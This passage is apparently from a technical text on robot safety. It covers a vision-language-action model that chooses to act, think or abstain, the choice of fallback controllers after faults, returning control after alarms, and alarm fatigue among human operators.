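Some robots can decide whether to attempt a task before they start moving, when declining is usually the safest way to stop. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) adds this decision to VLAs. The system combines the model's internal summaries of the camera image and the instruction, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the result to the nearest of three clusters from earlier runs. A small network then chooses whether to act, think or abstain.

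"Act" runs the policy as usual, and "abstain" declines the task. "Think" makes the model describe the scene and possible subgoals, adds this text to the instruction and computes the score again. The robot proceeds only if the second result is "act". The system needs recorded failures for training, because Izzo and colleagues used successful runs as examples of "act", failed runs as examples of "abstain", and mixtures of the two groups' features as examples of "think".

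They tested it with two VLAs, SmolVLA and $\pi_0$, on 720 simulated episodes each. Of the 682 refusals, 641 (94%) prevented a failure. Most of the tasks were deliberately altered, which made failures common. On the unaltered tasks, only 22 of 29 refusals (76%) prevented a failure. This is the base-rate effect again, and the share would probably fall further for a policy that rarely fails.

The system also completed 23 more episodes than the unmodified policy with SmolVLA and 48 more with $\pi_0$. Some of this gain must come from random variation between runs. In one set of tasks with moved objects, $\pi_0$ went from one success in 30 episodes to three, although none of the runs that went ahead had used the "think" step, and "act" leaves the policy unchanged.

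The researchers ran each method 90 times on a real robot arm, with 30 runs on familiar tasks, 30 on tasks with unfamiliar distracting objects and 30 on tasks well outside the policy's training.

| Outcome of 90 runs | Policy alone | With the three responses |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 40 | 48 |
| Failure | 50 | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 40 |

Of the 40 refusals, 34 prevented a failure and six were unnecessary. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad a failure is compared with an unnecessary refusal. If the robot would only drop a block, a developer may prefer to let it try, but if it would break equipment, six unnecessary refusals are acceptable.

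The decision delays the first movement by about 0.5 seconds for "act" and 1.6 seconds for "think", which is acceptable for an arm that is standing still. But the system decides only once per episode, so it can't react if a person bumps the arm halfway through. Reacting to a bump requires one of the runtime monitors described in the previous section.

### Choosing a fallback that still works

A fallback is useful only if it still works after the fault. If the lander's left engine fails, a simpler controller that relies on that engine is no better than the original policy. A stuck tilt sensor would mislead both controllers if both used its readings. The 2023 system by Sinha and colleagues handles sensor faults by restricting the fallback to measurements that remain reliable. Less obviously, a state that is new to the task policy may well be new to a learned recovery policy too.

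Engineers can test this before deployment by starting the fallback at many points during each simulated fault, including late ones, and recording how often it reaches safety. A test that starts the fallback only from normal states would give too favourable a value for $H_f$ in the decision rule.

### Handing control back

A detector can stop raising alarms while the fault remains. A dead left engine, for example, goes undetected as long as the fallback doesn't fire it. The original policy may then regain control, and the problem returns when it next tries to use the engine. Conversely, a detector fitted to the original policy's clean runs may keep flagging the fallback's slow, careful movements, so the original policy never regains control.

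The systems described here differ in when they return to normal operation after an alarm. Recovery RL returns control to the task policy as soon as that policy proposes an action with a low enough estimated risk. This can happen at the next step, so control may switch back and forth near the risk threshold. AESOP resumes the normal plan if the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless. The 2023 controller never returns to normal operation, and Sinha and colleagues leave that capability for future work.

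Setting a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it reduces rapid switching. So does a waiting period like the one Biré and colleagues use before an expert hands back control. Neither measure reveals a dormant fault, which requires a separate test that uses the suspect part under safe conditions, such as a short burn of the left engine at high altitude. If no safe test exists, it is better for the fallback to finish the episode and for a person to inspect the machine afterwards.

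### Alarms that people ignore

If every alarm goes to a person and few are real, that person may well learn to dismiss them. With the rates from the base-rate example, an operator who supervises 100 episodes a day would see about five false alarms a day and a real one roughly every ten days. Dismissing every alarm would be correct 98% of the time. If the operator investigates only one alarm in five, the effective detection rate falls from 95% to 19%.

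Unfamiliar surroundings can make this much worse. In a simulated driving test by Sinha and colleagues, a detector based on image features had a false-alarm rate of 5% when its reference data included the test routes. The rate rose to 57% when the data came only from other routes, because the detector flagged ordinary streets that were new to it. If a car called its operator at that rate, the operator would soon stop paying attention.

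One remedy is to call the operator only for alarms that pass a second check, while the machine handles weak alarms automatically with mild responses such as slowing down. The AESOP paper also suggests learning from the language model's classifications, so that a harmless object triggers the slow check only once. But if the language model wrongly classified a dangerous object as harmless, the detector would ignore that object from then on, so a person should review these classifications before they are added to the reference data.
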